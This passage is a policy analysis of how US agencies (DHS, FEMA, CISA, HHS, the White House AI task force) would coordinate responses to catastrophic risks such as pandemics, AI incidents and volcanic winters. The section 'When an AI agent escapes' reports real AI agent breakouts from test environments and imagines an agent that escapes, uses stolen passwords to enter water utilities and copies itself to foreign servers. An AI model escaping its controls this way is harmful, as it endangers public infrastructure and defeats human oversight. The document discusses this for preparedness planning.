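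The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity and other uses with both civilian and military value, and on the control of models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

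Clayton also became acting national cyber director in November, when the previous director left. Clayton now leads the intelligence community, the AI task force and, at least until the Senate confirms a new cyber director, the White House cyber office. In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026), a former CISA official suggested that this could concentrate more authority in the White House.

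Congress left the Director of National Intelligence off the 2022 Act's list of partners, but the Director now leads the government's main effort on one of the threats the Act covers. This is strong evidence that a president who considers a risk urgent may prefer a trusted official close to the White House to the department with the statutory duty. It doesn't show that the arrangement will last, or that anyone on the task force has time to consider the next 30 years.

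### When an AI agent escapes

Suppose an AI company is testing an agent, a model that can carry out long tasks by itself. The agent gets out of its test environment, finds stolen passwords and enters the control systems of several water utilities.

The first part of this has already happened. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months afterward, and some only after independent researchers had found them. In the water case, the first evidence would probably be in the company's logs. If its engineers missed that evidence or didn't report it, the government might not find out until a utility called about pumps behaving strangely.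 Michael's reporting system could shorten that delay if companies use it promptly.

Someone then has to stop the agent. If it is running on the company's computers, the company can shut it down in minutes. If it has copied itself to rented servers in three countries, the FBI, intelligence agencies, cloud companies and foreign governments would all have to help. CISA could advise the utilities, warn others and order civilian federal agencies to fix the same flaw, but it could not order a city's water department to do anything. It would also have to work through the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is responsible for the water sector.

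The utilities might hesitate to share what they knew. A 2015 law protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire in December 2026. According to Reuters, the task force discussed ways for infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. CISA routinely handles such reports, and reporting would be easier if the agency were clearly involved.

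FEMA could bring drinking water to the affected cities and pay for much of it under an emergency declaration. Someone would then have to find out how the agent escaped. DHS's former Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, might have done this. Huffman dismissed its members, among others, in January 2025, while the board was examining the hacking of nine American telecommunications companies.

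If someone deliberately used an AI model to help design a pathogen, the only unusual evidence might be a series of conversations on the AI company's servers. The threat would then become a pandemic like the one described earlier, with HHS holding most of the authority. If the danger came from a foreign developer, the Commerce Department could restrict exports of advanced chips and the State Department could negotiate, but DHS has no comparable means of pressure.

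AI could also cause harm too gradually for anyone to report an incident. Utilities, hospitals and banks might give more decisions to the same few models until their staff could no longer do the work themselves. A fault in one model could then disrupt several services at once. CISA's analysts already look for shared weaknesses, such as a pump that most gas companies buy, and a widely used model is the same kind of weakness. DHS may have the most to add on AI here, because a single hospital can't see how many other services depend on its supplier.

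*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. This would give CISA a formal role and an ongoing reason to work with AI companies on protecting models and data centers, but not the power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

### A failure of the world's harvests

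Suppose Indonesia has a volcanic eruption larger than Tambora's in 1815, which led to snow in New England the following June and failed crops in Europe. No ash falls on the United States, but sulfur spreads through the upper atmosphere, and the next two or three growing seasons are cold.

Scientists would provide much of the warning. The US Geological Survey helps other countries monitor dangerous volcanoes. NASA's satellites can measure the sulfur from an eruption, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, could help estimate the resulting cooling. Within weeks, officials might know that the next harvest was in danger, but governors would have no damage to show in a request for disaster aid.

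The size of the shortage would matter much more than FEMA's skill at delivering food. If the world's grain stores held 30 percent of a year's consumption, which is close to recent levels, they could cover a 10 percent shortfall for three years but a 20 percent shortfall for only 18 months. In practice, many countries would run out sooner, because governments with large reserves would keep their grain, and China holds roughly half of the total.

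The United States grows far more grain than its people eat, so it could probably avoid famine if officials redirected grain from fuel and animal feed to people. About a third of the corn crop goes to ethanol. The EPA, after consulting the departments of Agriculture and Energy, can relax the rule that requires biofuel in gasoline if the rule would severely harm the economy. Several governors asked it to do so during the 2012 drought, but it refused. The Department of Agriculture publishes monthly estimates of world crops and has the expertise to plan these changes. Its Commodity Credit Corporation can also borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury. But the government no longer keeps a grain reserve. It sold the last of the grain in its humanitarian trust in 2008 and now holds cash, which is much less useful when countries are competing to buy wheat.

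The most difficult decision would be whether to restrict exports. In 1973 the Nixon administration briefly banned soybean exports to hold down prices at home, and Japan, a major customer, began helping Brazil grow more. A ban during a volcanic winter could starve people in countries that import most of their grain, and those countries might stop selling fertilizer or medicines in return. Commerce has the tools to restrict exports, Agriculture has the expertise on crops, and State would have to deal with the consequences abroad. Only the president could settle a serious dispute among the three.

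DHS would have a supporting role. CISA could work out which fuels and chemicals food producers need most. FEMA could help states feed people who had lost their incomes, but it could only fill gaps left by shops and farms. The country's 340 million people eat about a billion meals a day. The 2022 Act doesn't require DHS to consult the Department of Agriculture when it plans for such a food shortage.

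An abrupt climate shift would be harder to recognize. Atlantic Ocean currents carry heat northward, and scientists have measured their strength continuously since 2004, with NOAA's support. If the currents weakened sharply, harvests in Europe and the tropics could suffer for decades. Nobody could say exactly when the shift began, since some years would still be good and each bad one could look like ordinary weather. The same departments would have to manage food supplies in response to a trend that experts were still debating. DHS has almost no influence over prevention, which would mean cutting greenhouse gas emissions and so depends on Congress, the EPA, the Department of Energy and other countries.

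### Planning for consequences or preventing causes

All three cases could leave people short of food, water, power or medical care, and local officials struggling to keep order. The best argument for DHS is that its all-hazards planning would help in each of them. A city that can run its water system without the grid is safer from solar storms, hackers, escaped AI agents and threats nobody has thought of yet.

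Recent events support the argument. After a series of technology failures in November 2026, including one that grounded flights, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged organizations to become more resilient whether or not an attack was to blame. Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, reported Andersen's concern that attention to AI-driven hacking might have overshadowed the wider problem. CISA had also just given its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and national preparedness, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, and DHS knows this kind of work well.

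However, these shared consequences differ by cause. After an earthquake, FEMA can send in repair crews. In a pandemic, the crews may be sick. If an AI agent caused the damage, it might keep breaking the systems they repair. In a volcanic winter, trucks and warehouses would still work, but there would be too little grain to distribute. General plans are a good start, but each of these cases also needs people who understand the cause.

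A more basic objection is that relief is useless after extinction and may achieve little after an irreversible loss of control. For threats of that size, critics of the DHS approach can reasonably argue that the government should focus on prevention, and that much prevention happens abroad.

A hypothetical example shows how much this objection matters. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone releases an exceptionally dangerous pathogen this century, a 1 in 10 chance that it then kills most people, and a 1 in 20 chance that the survivors never rebuild after that. The overall chance of permanent collapse is 1 in 20,000, and halving any one of the three probabilities halves it. Screening DNA orders makes a release less likely, and vaccines and protective equipment make it less likely that a release kills most people. Stored food, working water systems and surviving local governments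 make it more likely that the survivors rebuild.

Relief as well as prevention can reduce the risk of extinction, because extinction can happen in stages and FEMA's kind of planning could stop a catastrophe from reaching the last one. But relief only helps if there are survivors it can reach. If a pathogen could reach and kill everyone, or an AI system kept working against humans, the probability that the catastrophe would lead to extinction would be close to 1, and better water systems would hardly lower it. Nearly all the reduction in risk would then have to come from prevention.

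The balance also depends on whether anyone can prevent the event. Nobody can stop a supereruption, so the government can only plan for the consequences, and much of that planning belongs to Agriculture, Commerce and State rather than FEMA. For pathogens, prevention and consequence planning are both valuable, and HHS leads most of each. CISA can prevent some cyberattacks. In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) proposed building national AI policy around capability, control and continuity. DHS could do a great deal for continuity but has little say over capability or control.

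The claim that prevention is mostly international holds for foreign laboratories, nuclear arsenals and greenhouse gases. It is less convincing for AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic and several other leading developers are American companies. Congress could require them to report dangerous tests or delay a release without waiting for a treaty, and it could have DHS enforce those requirements. Dealing with developers in other countries would still require diplomacy, but much of the work could begin in the United States.

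Even with a very good plan for handling the consequences of a catastrophe, the government faces a difficult choice between spending on response and spending on prevention. The next billion dollars could buy generators and food, or it could pay for DNA screening and safety tests on AI models. DHS would be judging its own programs against those of HHS and Commerce, and it would understand its own best.

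## Whether DHS can direct other departments

The Secretary of Homeland Security can settle a dispute between FEMA and CISA, because both belong to DHS. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) holds the same rank and also answers to the president, so if HHS wanted the next billion dollars for DNA screening and FEMA wanted it for generators, neither secretary could overrule the other.

### What coordination takes

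A coordinator needs to be able to convene people, set priorities, assign tasks, move money and settle disputes. Convening people is the easiest of these. In the first weeks of an engineered pandemic, the coordinator would have to get the CDC, customs officers and diplomats into the same meeting, then decide whether hospital tests matter more than airport screening. The coordinator would also have to give each agency a job and a deadline, find the money, and make a decision when two departments disagreed.

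| Power | What DHS has | Who can go further |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | Can bring departments together on domestic disasters and the 2022 Act's assessment | White House staff, on any subject |
| Set priorities | Writes national response plans and standards, and attaches conditions to its grants | The president |
| Assign tasks | FEMA can pay other agencies for specific disaster work | The president |
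| Move money | Controls FEMA's disaster fund and, within limits, its own budget | The White House budget office proposes, Congress decides |
| Settle disputes | The Secretary can do this inside DHS | The National Security Council, and finally the president |

DHS can also create or close the forums in which companies meet officials, but these forums work only as long as companies want to attend. Geller (2026) reports in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* that the administration's 2025 decision to scrap the old infrastructure councils angered experts and infrastructure operators.

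Congress has sometimes given a coordinator a say over other departments' budgets. The White House drug policy office reviews what departments plan to spend on drug control each year and certifies whether the amount is adequate. The Director of National Intelligence, who works outside the White House, develops a budget for intelligence agencies that are mostly inside the Defense Department. So a coordinator doesn't have to be on the president's staff to have financial influence, but Congress created that arrangement only after the September 11 attacks, in a 2004 law. The Secretary of Homeland Security has no similar role in what other departments spend on catastrophic risk.

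### The 2003 directive

The Secretary's broadest claim to coordinate other departments comes from a directive that President Bush signed on February 28, 2003, the day before most of DHS's agencies joined the department. According to an article in Domestic Preparedness, a 1988 order had divided emergency duties among departments, but it focused on nuclear attack and seemed obsolete once terrorism became the main worry.

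The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003) makes the Secretary "the principal Federal official for domestic incident management." The Secretary must coordinate the federal resources used in a response if any one of these conditions applies:

- another federal department asks for the Secretary's help;
- state and local authorities are overwhelmed and ask for federal help;
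- more than one federal department has become substantially involved;
- the president tells the Secretary to take charge.

Almost any catastrophe would meet these conditions within days because it would involve several departments. The Secretary's duty to coordinate would then begin without a request from a governor or an order from the president.

Bush's directive also gave DHS some influence before a disaster. It required every department to adopt a common incident management system written by DHS and to revise its plans to fit a new national response plan. From fiscal year 2005, departments also had to make adoption of the system a condition of the preparedness grants they gave. This is the clearest case of DHS setting rules that other departments had to follow, though the Secretary first had to submit both the system and the plan to a White House council for review.

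The same directive leaves every department's legal authority intact. Other departments must cooperate with the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only "as appropriate and consistent with their own responsibilities." For example, the Attorney General still leads criminal investigations of terrorism, and the Secretary of State coordinates work with other countries.

Prevention is mostly outside the Secretary's control too. In HSPD-5, Bush set the government the aim of preventing, preparing for, responding to and recovering from attacks and disasters, but the sentence that gives the Secretary a coordinating role leaves out "prevent." The directive would therefore be little help to a Secretary who wanted to coordinate DNA screening or safety tests on AI models.

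The directive has the president's homeland security and national security advisers coordinate policy between departments but gives them no authority to issue orders. Their influence comes from access, because the departments know an adviser can take a dispute to the president the same afternoon.

FEMA's position is similar. *6 U.S.C. § 314* requires its Administrator to provide the federal leadership necessary to prepare for and respond to disasters. The International Association of Emergency Managers' *Modernizing FEMA* (2025) argues that this is not enough because FEMA can pay other agencies to act but "lacks the directive authority" to make them act on time or to waive procedures that slow them down. The association wants Congress to take FEMA out of DHS and give it that authority and direct access to the president.

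Its members depend on FEMA's grants and training, so they have an interest in a stronger FEMA, but their account fits the law. The complaint about access is weaker, because the Administrator is already the president's principal adviser on emergency management by statute, and the president may bring the Administrator into the cabinet during a disaster. A president can also ignore an independent agency as easily as one inside DHS.

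### Who was in charge of COVID-19

The pandemic tested these arrangements in every state at once. Leadership changed several times in the first three months:

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 29 | The White House announced a coronavirus task force, led by HHS Secretary Alex Azar |
| January 31 | Azar declared a public health emergency |
| February 26 | Vice President Mike Pence took over the task force |
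| March 13 | President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act |
| March 19 | FEMA took over coordination of the federal response |
| March 20 | New York received the first major disaster declaration for the pandemic |
| April 11 | Wyoming became the 50th state to receive one |

On a plain reading of HSPD-5, the Secretary of Homeland Security should have been coordinating federal resources by early February, because more than one department was involved. The State Department was flying Americans home from Wuhan, the Defense Department was housing them on military bases, the CDC was monitoring them, and DHS was routing flights from China to selected airports. Yet HHS stayed in the lead for another six weeks, until the White House told FEMA to take over.

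HHS also had a good claim to lead the response to a pandemic. A 2006 law puts its Secretary in charge of the federal public health and medical response to emergencies, and HSPD-5 does not alter such authority. A pandemic is both a domestic incident and a medical emergency, so the Secretaries of Homeland Security and HHS could each cite a text that put them in charge.

HHS had identified this problem a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, in a 2019 exercise called Crimson Contagion that simulated an influenza virus spreading from China to the United States. Participants were unsure what each federal agency was supposed to do, and HHS concluded that the laws giving it the lead were inadequate and sometimes in conflict.

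In March 2020 Congress added $45 billion to the Disaster Relief Fund, and a year later it added another $50 billion. President Trump also gave DHS some unusually strong powers. On March 27, 2020, he gave the Secretary of Homeland Security parts of his authority under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. A week later he told the Secretary to use that law to get masks from 3M. FEMA then restricted exports of some masks and gloves.

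Trump set the priorities in the largest single decision about the fund. In August 2020, after extra unemployment benefits had expired and Congress had failed to agree on new ones, he ordered FEMA to spend up to $44 billion from the fund on payments to people who had lost wages. That was nearly as much as Congress had added to the fund in March. FEMA paid the money and state unemployment offices distributed it, but neither FEMA nor the Secretary had chosen wage support over other uses, such as more protective equipment or a reserve for the hurricane season.

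Confusion about roles continued after FEMA took over. In the summer of 2020, responsibility for medical supplies began moving back to HHS. In September, GAO recommended that HHS and FEMA write down who would do what. Both HHS and DHS disagreed, pointing to the work they had already done on supplies. In January 2022, GAO put HHS's leadership of public health emergencies on its list of high-risk government programs. GAO had found the same failings for more than a decade, including unclear roles for agencies.

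Supporters of DHS could cite GAO's findings as a reason to give the department the lead from the start. That would have avoided a change of command mid-crisis, but HHS would still have had the doctors, the laboratories and the legal power to approve tests and vaccines. The COVID-19 response is strong evidence that DHS can run a very large response when the president backs it. It also suggests that a directive naming the Secretary as principal official has little effect until the president acts on it.

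### Answering to many committees

Congress makes coordination harder by dividing its oversight of DHS. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees, and it recommended a single main committee for homeland security in each chamber. Later counts exceeded 100. The House made its Committee on Homeland Security permanent in 2005, but other committees kept much of their jurisdiction. For example, the House transportation committee still oversees FEMA's disaster work, which probably explains why it receives reports under the 2022 Act.

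Hearings and briefings take up officials' time, but the more serious difficulty is that no committee has to weigh one part of the problem against another. If the administration wanted to move $1 billion from FEMA's generators to DNA screening at HHS, the appropriations subcommittee that funds DHS would have to give up money for a program it oversees so that the subcommittee that funds HHS could spend it. The authorizing committees for disasters and for health would also have their own views.

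A coordinator in the White House would face the same subcommittees. But members could reasonably suspect DHS of protecting its own budget.

### Who is writing the new policy

President Trump's March 2025 order on preparedness shows how the current administration divides this work. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) , which began the move away from all-hazards policy, also calls for states, local governments and individuals to take more responsibility for preparedness. NACo's *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*, from the National Association of Counties, points out that the order itself transfers no duties or costs. It mainly commissions strategies, reviews and recommendations, and DHS leads only one of them:

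| Product | Leader | Due | Public result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Resilience Strategy | National security adviser | June 2025 | Published June 2026 |
| Review of infrastructure policy | National security adviser | September 2025 | None |
| Review of continuity policy | National security adviser | September 2025 | None |
| Review of preparedness and response policy, including HSPD-5 | National security adviser | November 2025 | None |
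| National Risk Register | National security adviser, with the White House budget office | November 2025 | None |
| Changes to the national-functions frameworks | Secretary of Homeland Security | March 2026 | None |

The reviews and the DHS proposal go to the president, so some of them could exist without being public. The register is less likely to exist unpublished, because it is supposed to guide private and state investment as well as federal budgets. The White House still described the register as forthcoming when it released the resilience strategy on June 24, 2026 (date from IANS's *Trump unveils strategy to shield US from threats*, 2026).

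The order gives DHS a narrow job. According to the order, federal preparedness relies on too many overlapping lists of "functions," including CISA's National Critical Functions and the support functions in FEMA's response plans. The Secretary has to propose changes that would make the federal role easier for states and citizens to understand. DHS can't finish even this job without the White House, because the proposal must go through the National Security Council's process for consulting other departments before the national security adviser sends it to the president. Consulting the other departments makes sense, since some of the lists cover the whole government.

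The National Risk Register matters more for catastrophic risk because, unlike FEMA's index, it could help officials choose between very different dangers. Because the budget office is involved, the register is more likely to affect spending than anything DHS has produced. In March 2025, according to MeriTalk, the officials responsible for it were Michael Waltz, then national security adviser, and Russell Vought, the budget director. DHS has ranked national risks since 2011 but has no named role in the register beyond that of a "relevant" agency.

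The register may also be too narrow. The order limits it to "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure, related systems and their users. On a plain reading, that covers a solar storm or a cyberattack but not accidents, such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory or an AI system failing in a way nobody intended. The resilience strategy also calls for realistic assessments "rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios." An analyst could defend including nuclear war or a severe pandemic as realistic, since both have partial precedents. Including a danger that has never occurred would be much harder to defend, however serious the danger.

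The strategy does support federal work on catastrophes, because it reserves the federal role for events that no state can manage alone, and a global catastrophe would certainly qualify. If the administration applied that principle consistently, it would spend less effort on ordinary floods and more on the worst cases, but the wording about speculative scenarios suggests that it may not.

In late November 2026, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced another initiative from the president's office, a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" undertaken at his direction. CISA is still formally the national coordinator for infrastructure, so it may do much of the daily work. But "whole-of-government" doesn't specify which official can direct the Energy Department or the Environmental Protection Agency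 to do something it doesn't want to do.

### Three possible roles

DHS could be the lead coordinator of catastrophic-risk work, provide the staff for a White House coordinator, or only respond when something goes wrong.

In a 2020 study for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, former DHS officials Thomas Warrick and Caitlin Durkovich argued that DHS should lead the country's defense against major nonmilitary threats, including pandemics and cyberattacks, because the military already leads against military ones. DHS has a permanent staff, offices across the country and a legal duty to assess these risks. Biden's 2024 infrastructure memorandum already gave the Secretary a similar role in that one field.

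The Secretary would still need authority over other departments' priorities and budgets. A president could order those departments to follow DHS's priorities on catastrophic risk, as George W. Bush ordered them to adopt its incident management system. Congress could also require DHS to review their budgets each year, as the Office of National Drug Control Policy does. Without both powers, the Secretary would have to rely on voluntary cooperation. Even with them, the other secretaries would probably appeal to the president often.

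Some people closely involved with DHS have wanted the White House to lead instead. Tom Ridge, the department's first Secretary, and former senator Joe Lieberman, who sponsored legislation to create it, co-chaired a commission on biological threats that in 2015 recommended putting the vice president in charge of biodefense. The commission reasoned that the work crossed so many departments that only someone with the president's authority could direct it. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, has drafted a bill with a similar aim. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Coordination on Adaptation and Resilience for Security Act of 2026* (2026) would have the president choose a chief resilience officer from the staff of the National Security Council.

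A White House lead would need analysts, and DHS could supply them. DHS would maintain the risk assessment, collect other departments' plans, run exercises and bring unresolved disputes to the White House. The White House lead would make the decisions and could enforce them, while the records and expertise would stay in a department that keeps most of its staff after an election. The closest published design is the jointly chaired committee in the original 2022 bill.

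White House offices tend to lose their staff, sometimes quickly. Trump removed Waltz in May 2025, made Secretary of State Marco Rubio acting adviser, and cut the council's staff sharply the same month. That left fewer people to write the five products the adviser had been told to lead. Congress created a White House pandemic office in December 2022, and by mid-2025 it had hardly any staff. According to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Clayton is holding three posts while Kirsten Davies waits for the Senate to confirm her as national cyber director. An official with three jobs needs a reliable staff elsewhere, but it is unclear whether DHS could provide one, since its own proposal under the 2025 order is also overdue.

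The narrowest role, response only, fits the administration's current direction. The resilience strategy treats federal help as reinforcement for states that have run out of resources, and the administration has also proposed transferring the main functions of infrastructure governance to them. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could approve that change or rebuild the national partnership system instead. States know their own water plants and hospitals, and a smaller federal role might push some of them to prepare better. But a state can't monitor foreign laboratories or work out how a grid failure in one region would affect the rest of the country. And if the emergency managers got FEMA moved out of DHS, the department would lose most of its response role too.

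A response agency also needs some say in what the country prepares for. By the time FEMA took over the COVID-19 response, every state already wanted the same masks and ventilators. FEMA could buy and deliver supplies, but it had not been in charge in January, when they could have been ordered ahead of demand.

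## Leadership, staff, money and mission since 2025

The next assessment under the 2022 Act is due at the end of 2033, after two more presidential elections. Until then, someone at DHS has to follow the research, remember what RAND left out and keep asking other departments for their share of the plan. This work requires stability, and the department has had little of it. Since January 2025 it has had an acting Secretary, Benjamin Huffman, and two confirmed ones, Kristi Noem, who had left by May 2026, and Markwayne Mullin, the current Secretary. FEMA went more than a year and a half without a confirmed head, and CISA still doesn't have one.

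### Who ran FEMA

| Head of FEMA | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cameron Hamilton | January to May 2025 | Temporary |
| David Richardson | May to November 2025 | Temporary |
| Karen Evans | From December 2025 | Temporary |
| Bob Fenton | 2026, until August | Temporary |
| Cameron Hamilton | Since August 2026 | Confirmed by the Senate |

Hamilton, a former Navy SEAL, appears twice because DHS fired him and the president later brought him back. In the spring of 2025 he wrote a memo titled "Abolishing FEMA," according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s FEMA Pick Aimed to ‘Radically’ Shrink Disaster Agency* (2026). He then told a House subcommittee that he did not think eliminating the agency was "in the best interest of the American people." DHS removed him about a day later. The only reason it gave was Noem's right to choose her own staff, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's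 *Acting FEMA Administrator Dismissed After He Defends Agency at Congressional Hearing* (2025).

Richardson took over and tried to finish eliminating FEMA, but failed, and he has since written a book about it. In *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (Hersher, 2026), he recalls realizing early on that he would not be the one to shut the agency down, and he says the administration has now given up that goal. The Senate confirmed Hamilton on August 7, 2026, in a single vote with 73 other nominees.

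Long-range work suffers when an agency has only a temporary head. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, said in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026) that an acting administrator is "not in a position to bring new programs online." For example, FEMA rescinded its strategic plan in 2025, and GAO recommended a new one. DHS replied that the new plan would have to wait for a confirmed Administrator, and that a review of FEMA's staffing would have to wait for the outlines of the plan. A catastrophic-risk program would have faced the same delay.

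### The people FEMA lost

Frank reports from federal personnel records that FEMA's staff fell by 22 percent between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300, which implies about 26,000 at the start. Firings, buyouts and a government-wide hiring freeze left the agency smaller than at any time since April 2020. In August 2026 GAO warned that FEMA was in danger of critically low staffing. FEMA officials told the auditors they were working in "uncertainty and confusion."

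Some of the warnings came from within the administration. Victoria Barton, a political appointee who ran FEMA's communications, warned of the agency's growing operational risk in a series of memos in January and February 2026, according to E&E News' *Trump appointee raised alarm about FEMA’s ‘increased operational risk’*. Her first warning came weeks before a funding lapse partly shut down DHS.

FEMA could have lost more staff. News reports described a fight over a proposal, in drafts of a presidential review of the agency, to cut its staff by half. In September 2026 a court ruled against halving the workforce. The ruling limits the cuts a future Secretary can make deliberately, but it can't bring back people who have already left or attract applicants to replace them.

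Net losses of 22 percent in 17 months equal about 16 percent a year. If a ten-person catastrophic-risk team shrank at that rate from the end of 2026, it would have about three people when the next assessment came due. FEMA probably won't keep shrinking that fast. Fugate credits Fenton with restarting hiring and training in the months before Hamilton returned, but he also noted that Fenton concentrated on operations rather than policy. That focus is sensible for an agency entering hurricane season, but it makes the 2022 Act's annex less likely to appear.

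### What the Review Council proposed

President Trump created the FEMA Review Council by executive order in January 2025, with the Secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense as co-chairs. At about the same time, he dismissed every member of the National Advisory Council, which Congress had set up to advise FEMA's Administrator. The Review Council's report was due in late 2025, but after several extensions, the members approved it on May 7, 2026.

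The public had sent in more than 11,700 comments. The Congressional Research Service reports that one outside group's analysis found most supported keeping FEMA's capacity while making reforms. The council's own summary listed slow funding, bureaucracy and a shortage of staff among the common complaints.

The final report called for moving staff out of Washington and reducing their number. It also proposed changing how federal money reaches states:

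| Subject | Proposal |
|---|---|
| When a state qualifies | Raise the damage thresholds to account for inflation |
| How FEMA pays for rebuilding | Give a lump sum up front, set by a formula, instead of reimbursing each project |
| The state's share of the cost | Vary it to reward states that prepare |
| Help for survivors | Make one direct payment to people whose homes are uninhabitable |
| Mitigation after a disaster | Favor properties that flood repeatedly, and critical infrastructure |

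The higher thresholds would hardly affect federal aid after a catastrophe. Suppose a state of 5 million people now qualifies at $2 of damage per resident, or $10 million, and the threshold doubles. The state would lose federal help with a $15 million flood, but a months-long blackout would cost billions and qualify under either rule. Handling fewer small floods would give FEMA more time for catastrophes, but this benefit would be partly offset because FEMA would have fewer chances to practice with the state officials it would need in one.

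A formula would set lump-sum payments from the characteristics of the hazard and the number of people affected, so FEMA could pay before inspectors had counted the damage. That would be very useful in the twelve-state blackout, where much of the harm would come from lost power rather than wrecked buildings. But the formula would have to be written in advance. Wind speed is a reasonable measure of a hurricane, but it is much less clear what FEMA would measure for an engineered pathogen or an AI agent operating uncontrolled in the water system. The Congressional Research Service also notes that some earlier awards based on large up-front estimates ran late and over budget.

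The variable cost share may be the best of these ideas for long-range risk because it would give states a financial reason to prepare years ahead. But the report doesn't discuss the future of FEMA's pre-disaster mitigation funding.

At least half of the council's recommendations need action by Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026). The council wanted the changes phased in over two to three years. Counting from May 2026, they would be finished between spring 2028 and spring 2029, which could be after a new president takes office in January 2029.

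### Mission creep and its critics

The council made a serious argument for a smaller FEMA. According to The Washington Times (2026), it concluded that the agency turns local disasters into national ones too quickly and delays decisions that states are ready to make, and it blamed mission creep and a growing Washington bureaucracy. Complaints about federal aid for small disasters long predate this administration. GAO and FEMA had both found that the threshold for rebuilding aid was too low, but heavy criticism had led FEMA to suspend earlier attempts to change how it judges requests.

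"Mission creep", though, can mean either paying for floods that a state could afford or taking on unfamiliar emergencies that no particular agency is responsible for. Catastrophic-risk work would add more of those emergencies. Deanne Criswell, FEMA's Administrator under President Biden, said other agencies had called on FEMA for decades because it knows how to set up coordination, according to the Congressional Research Service. On that account, FEMA's mission grew because presidents and departments kept needing that skill. A council that wants FEMA back at its core mission could easily cut this emergency work along with the flood payments.

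CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access* reports an analysis warning that the overhaul would limit survivors' access to aid and shift the burden to state and local agencies. Supporters of the overhaul might agree that they aim to shift that burden.

*Stretched Thin* (2026), published in July by the Democratic staff of a House Transportation and Infrastructure subcommittee, accuses DHS of diverting FEMA's resources to immigration enforcement and weakening the country's readiness for disasters. The report is partisan, and Democrats had an obvious reason to publish it in an election year. But of the criticisms, this one matters most for a long-term mission at DHS, because catastrophic-risk staff would be even easier to reassign than disaster staff, and nobody would notice their absence for years.

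### A narrower definition of emergency management

In late September 2026 Hamilton issued a memorandum to FEMA that redefined emergency management, effective immediately, as "the strategic coordination of emergency services to protect life, property, and continuity of operations" (Gardner 2026, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*).

*Principles of Emergency Management* (2007), published by the International Association of Emergency Managers (IAEM), defines the job more broadly, as creating a framework within which communities "reduce vulnerability to hazards and cope with disasters." Its mission statement covers mitigation, preparation, response and recovery, and its first principle is that managers should consider all hazards and all phases.

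Hamilton's sentence leaves out reducing vulnerability. Emergency services normally means firefighters, police, ambulance crews and similar responders, who act once something has gone wrong. An official can coordinate them in a blackout, but they have no role in estimating risk over the next 30 years, moving a town away from the sea, or making a water plant able to run without the grid. These measures all aim to make a community less vulnerable before an emergency.

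The new wording keeps continuity of operations, which is part of catastrophe planning, and "strategic" could cover work years ahead. A short, clear mission also has some merit at an agency that has lost a fifth of its staff, because FEMA would be no use in a catastrophe if it tried to do everything and did the basic coordination badly.

A memorandum also can't change the U.S. Code, which still gives FEMA a mission that includes preparedness and mitigation for all hazards, and the Administrator still shares the duties in the 2022 Act. The definition is more likely to affect work that has no deadline. Suppose a FEMA manager can assign one spare planner to either a training course for county emergency centers or the catastrophic annex. Most managers would choose the course because it fits Hamilton's definition exactly, while the annex fits only in part, has no due date, and would commit FEMA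 to an exercise a year later.

### Telling states to handle most disasters

On October 20, 2026, Hamilton told state officials at a National Emergency Management Association meeting in Little Rock to build up their financial reserves and emergency capabilities so they could handle most disasters themselves (Williams, 2026, *FEMA Chief Tells States*). Many states answered that they can't. Hopkins (2026), in *They Just Cancelled Your Disaster Insurance. Nobody Sent You the Letter*, a newsletter strongly hostile to the administration, adds that POLITICO obtained a recording, that Hamilton wanted fewer federal disaster declarations, and that the changes could begin within six months.

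Hamilton was less specific in public. On November 19 he told a House panel that FEMA needed "immediate, commonsense and lasting" reform and that stronger states would make a stronger nation, but he gave no details of the changes, according to News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026).

This policy is reasonable for ordinary disasters if states have time to prepare. A state that expects to pay for its own flood damage may stop approving houses on the flood plain. The reserves would help less in a catastrophe. A governor can use them to buy generators when neighboring states don't need any, but in a national blackout every governor would be bidding for the same machines. State preparation therefore has to be accompanied by a federal plan for disasters that overwhelm all the states at once, which the 2022 Act calls for.

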